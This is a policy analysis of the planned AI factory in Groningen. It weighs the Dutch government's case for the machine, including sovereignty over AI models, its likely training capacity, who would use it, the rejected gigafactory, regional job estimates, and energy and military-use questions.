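The EU has 5% of the world's advanced computing power and the United States has 74%, according to the Wennink report, a 2025 study of the Netherlands' future prosperity that the Ministerie van Economische Zaken cites. Ministers had earlier told the Tweede Kamer that 73% of foundation models, the large general models that developers build applications on, come from the United States. Dutch hospitals, companies and ministries that build on these models would have no quick replacement if an American company withdrew them or the American government restricted access.

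Ministers argued that people who have developed advanced AI themselves are better able to understand the American models, and that the Netherlands could concentrate on specialist ones. Neither argument requires the country to match the United States. The skills take years to build, so it would be too late to start after losing access to the American models.

Sensitive data is another reason to have a machine in the Netherlands. Some organisations are not allowed to send their data abroad, or refuse to, so Kemman and colleagues thought that more of them might be able to use a Dutch machine than a foreign one. Lifelines, the northern health study, sees the factory as a place where researchers could work with its data safely under European law.

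According to *Meerwaarde van een AI-gigafabriek in Nederland*, a study by the research firm Ecorys (van Benthem, van Ossenbruggen et al., 2025), a national site reduces dependence on foreign capacity only if computing power is scarce or other EU countries put their own users first. The study is about an AI gigafactory, but its reasoning also applies to Groningen. Interviewees thought guaranteed access and national control mattered more than being close to the machine. Groningen offers such a guarantee, since the Dutch partners decide who gets half of the computing time. A larger stake in a foreign machine would also have bought a share of the computing time, but another country would have controlled the machine.

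### Chips, ownership and the cloud

The processors will almost certainly be American designs. NVIDIA, AMD, IBM and Cisco supplied information for the bid, according to *Q&A AI Factory*, and all four are American. Still, an American supplier cannot withdraw an installed computer as easily as a cloud subscription. The machine would keep running until it needed parts, software updates or a major upgrade, which would give the Netherlands a few years to find alternatives.

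EuroHPC will be the economic owner of the machine, which makes it more European than Dutch. This fits the ministers' formal aim, since they refer in their letters to autonomy for both the Netherlands and the EU, but it fits less well with talk of national independence.

The bigger problem comes when a product leaves the pre-commercial phase. Regional decision-makers pointed out that companies might train a model in a secure Dutch facility and then have to go back to Amazon or Google to run it. The regional briefing's answer is the planned handover to a commercial provider in the same data centre, though it acknowledges that the move would not be quite so simple. It adds that the expertise centre would help companies move and that ODC-Noord, a government data centre, had offered to run public bodies' applications. These arrangements do not oblige companies to choose a European provider.

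American providers also have most of the capacity. Van Benthem and colleagues list about 22,800 GPUs that cloud companies and universities offer in the Netherlands. About 14,700 of these (64%) belong to Microsoft, Google, Oracle and DigitalOcean. The figures are rough because few providers publish them. On this estimate, the 2,000 GPUs first planned for Groningen would add only 9% to the total, but they would nearly quadruple the number in the academic machines on the list.

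Companies can already avoid American clouds for many purposes. In March 2026 state secretary Aerdts told the Tweede Kamer that Dutch and European providers offer suitable cloud and AI services. Several government projects are trying out GPT-NL, the Dutch language model, and some public bodies are starting trials of AI tools that a Dutch company runs on hardware in the Netherlands. For everyday use of AI, contracts for such services probably reduce dependence more than the Groningen computer can.

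### How large a model could it train?

To estimate roughly what the machine could do, suppose that all 2,000 GPUs work on one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages only 40% of that, because processors spend time waiting for data and for one another.

2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each fragment of text. The run could therefore train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion fragments. That would be a substantial language model, though much smaller than the largest.

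In October 2025 van Benthem and colleagues wrote that training the most advanced new language and image models took around 10²⁶ operations or more. The Groningen machine would need about four years to perform that many, which is longer than the period of use the funders have paid for. Training a smaller model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would occupy the machine for about ten months.

The result would fall to about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations with 1,400 GPUs, and would double if the GPUs were twice as fast. The assumption that one user gets the whole machine for three months is the least realistic, because half of the time is for European calls and many Dutch users will want a share of the rest. A project that got a quarter of the GPUs for a month could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations.

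The machine therefore suits medium-sized language models and specialist models for areas such as proteins, weather or medical scans. A study for Invest-NL, the state investment company, gave similar advice. According to BOM's *The Netherlands must focus on next-gen and energy-efficient AI* (2025), it concluded that the country cannot and need not compete in ever larger language models, and is strongest where good data, energy-efficient technology and specialist knowledge are decisive. Better algorithms also help smaller machines. Ministers cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that progress does not come from faster chips alone. However, owners of larger machines can use better algorithms too.

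### Who needs such a machine?

The Dialogic study by Kemman and colleagues distinguishes three stages in the life of an AI model. The table shows their assessment of each stage and the users they expected to need it.

| Stage | Value of an AI factory | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model from scratch | High | Researchers, start-ups, possibly large companies |
| Adapting an existing model | Limited | Public bodies and smaller companies with more advanced applications |
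| Running a finished model | Little or none | Most public bodies and smaller companies |

When developers train a model from scratch, thousands of processors have to exchange data constantly, and a supercomputer's expensive internal network makes this possible. Running a finished model takes far less computing power per user, and cheaper hardware does it just as well. EuroHPC's 2024 rules also barred scientific users from spending their computing time on running models. Commercial users could do so, but they were entitled to only 20% of the capacity.

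The official case is weaker for smaller companies and public bodies, although they are among the main intended users. One of the ministries' stated goals is to speed up the use of AI by smaller companies. Most of these companies need advice and somewhere to run existing models, so the expertise centre will probably help them more than the supercomputer will. Kemman and colleagues saw a need for the factory in science and business but not in the public sector, though it would meet some wishes there, such as sharing scarce expertise.

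They could not tell how much of the total demand was for training, adapting or running models, because the three cases they had received did not contain enough evidence. Some demand might also arise only once the machine exists. They expected scientists, at least, to find good uses for almost any amount of computing power. But they rejected the argument that every student and every data scientist at an AI start-up should have a GPU, since a supercomputer is a wasteful way to run many small jobs.

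On several criteria, the difference between building at home and investing abroad was small:

- **Computing power.** In theory it hardly matters whether the machine is in the Netherlands or Finland, apart from limits on processing data abroad and practical problems such as moving very large datasets.
- **Economies of scale.** Both options let organisations share a machine that almost none of them could afford alone.
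- **Innovation in existing organisations.** Both options should produce more of it than using existing resources, and building at home probably the most.
- **Foreign companies and talent.** A Dutch machine might attract them, but the researchers could not say to what extent.

Kemman and colleagues' finding on the "flywheel effect" undermines part of the cabinet's case for building the machine in the Netherlands. Like the ministers, they expected a stronger effect from building it there, but mainly because that option funded more computing power. They thought the effect depended on people and organisations and had little to do with the machine's location, although they noted that opinions differed. A large enough investment abroad might therefore have had much the same effect.

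They concluded that building at home offered the largest possible gains and carried the largest risks. They questioned whether the extra benefit over investing abroad would justify the extra money, but added that governments cannot always support research efficiently. Ministers did not settle the question. Their December 2025 letter's section on value for money cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, but the letter does not estimate the factory's own contribution.

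### The gigafactory decision

The cabinet was more demanding when it considered an AI gigafactory, which Ecorys defined as a site with at least 100,000 GPUs. The gigafactory would cost 4 to 5 billion euros, including a state contribution, according to a presentation by van Ossenbruggen (2026). Ecorys found that a single large site would be useful mainly for training the next generation of the most advanced models, which no Dutch company could yet do. Several smaller sites would be enough to run existing models.

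On 31 March 2026 the cabinet decided not to commit any money. It had no room in the budget and was unsure whether Dutch organisations would soon need so much computing power. It also pointed to shortages of space and grid capacity. It preferred gigafactories funded entirely by the market, and noted that Dutch users could later buy time at European ones at market prices. A government note in the papers of the Eerste Kamer lists public investment in the Groningen factory among the alternatives. According to NVM, Han de Groot, whose company Volt had planned a gigafactory with the energy company Eneco, said they would carry on.

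Ecorys probably underestimated what a gigafactory could do. It put the output of 100,000 GPUs at about 10²⁵ operations a month, roughly a tenth of what the assumptions in the Groningen example give. This estimate does not affect its finding about Dutch companies, which is also relevant to Groningen. The AI factory is meant for smaller models, so it does not need a company that can train the most advanced ones. But the finding weakens the ministers' argument that the country could fall back on its own technology if it lost access to American models, because for now the fallback would be a less capable model.

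### What Groningen gets

The committee that advised on the regional contribution wanted Nij Begun money to go only to projects that clearly benefit Groningen. The regional briefing relied mainly on two studies to show that the AI factory would qualify.

The first is an impact analysis by the consultancy KplusV for the province and its development agency, NOM. KplusV found that Groningen scores poorly on employment and has room to improve incomes and productivity. The briefing concludes that the factory will have a large impact if it improves these figures, which is circular. The region needs more work and higher incomes on these findings, but a centre for AI specialists is an indirect way to provide them.

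The second is a study of demand by the firm Digityze, based on three group sessions and 14 further interviews. It found interest among health researchers, developers of autonomous systems, software companies and AI start-ups, public bodies and smaller companies. They wanted affordable computing power, trustworthy data and help with expertise. This is useful for designing the services, but it is weak evidence of how much people will use them, because it is easy to be enthusiastic about a facility that someone else pays for. This applies especially to start-ups, which expect to use it almost for free.

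The briefing estimated that the factory would create about 60 full-time jobs, 20 for the computer and its data centre and some 40 in the expertise centre and management. The region's contribution of 60 million euros works out to a million euros per job. Van Benthem and colleagues put the average Dutch data centre at 90 jobs. The number in Groningen may be lower than 60. The project leader at the Niemeyer building expected only about 25 people in the expertise centre, according to *Hoe gaat die AI-fabriek in Groningen eruitzien*, and Kemman and colleagues wrote that few of the computer's technicians would need to be on site.

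The region therefore hopes to benefit through the companies that the factory might attract or help. The briefing gives no estimate of this effect, because no comparable project existed. It cites instead the telecoms company KPN, whose arrival had boosted Groningen's IT sector. The comparison is of limited use, since KPN is a large commercial employer and the AI factory is a small public facility. According to Gemeente Groningen's *Ontwikkelingen AI Faciliteit*, the city expected that priority access at the lowest possible cost would make the region attractive to start-ups. But it is still uncertain whether the region has secured priority.

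The board of the National Programme Groningen was nevertheless enthusiastic, as Weijer (2025) reported in *Advies algemeen bestuur Nationaal Programma Groningen iz AI-fabriek*.

### Objections and replies

The sharpest doubts about need and value for money come from official documents, especially the Dialogic study and the questions from regional decision-makers. One decision-maker asked what problem an AI factory was meant to solve and warned against planning around what the factory could supply. In response, the briefing listed the five groups of users that Digityze had identified.

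In a parliamentary debate in December 2024, Henk Vermeer, an MP for the farmers' party BBB, supported the factory but passed on the provinces' worries about the landscape, electricity, water and waste heat. The minister at the time, Dirk Beljaarts, replied that the computer would take up about 250 square metres, or 20 parking spaces, and use about 10 MW, which he compared to two or three wind turbines, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025). His turbine comparison was too favourable, because turbines produce their maximum output only part of the time. But SURF later lowered its estimate to an average of 4.2 MW, which about three large turbines could supply over a year. The region also made it a condition that the factory must not add to grid congestion or use drinking water or surface water, according to Gemeente Westerkwartier.

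Another regional question was whether moving Snellius's successor to Groningen would mainly relieve Amsterdam's crowded grid or also bring talented people north. The briefing promised talent and new jobs, but acknowledged that the successor would make electricity use a bigger issue.

In November 2025 Frederik Jansen, an MP for the right-wing party FVD, asked how the government would spend the 200 million euros and whether Groningen would follow the example of the Czech AI factory (Jansen, 2025, *Vragen van het lid Frederik Jansen*). He described the Czech supercomputer as having about 1,600 ordinary processors and only 500 GPUs. Karremans gave him a broad split of the budget between the computer and the expertise centre. The early Dutch plan had four times as many GPUs as Jansen gave for the Czech machine, and EuroHPC's tender is for a machine optimised for AI.

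**Military use.** Regional decision-makers asked whether the factory would exclude military use, but some MPs wanted the defence ministry to take part. In the December 2024 debate, Jesse Six Dijkstra of the centrist party NSC asked whether the ministry could help pay for ethical applications with both civilian and military uses, and Vermeer asked about using the defence budget. Beljaarts said that talks were under way, and six months later Defence was one of the two largest contributors among the ministries. The regional briefing cited the EU's AI Act as an important framework for responsible use, but the act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military purposes.
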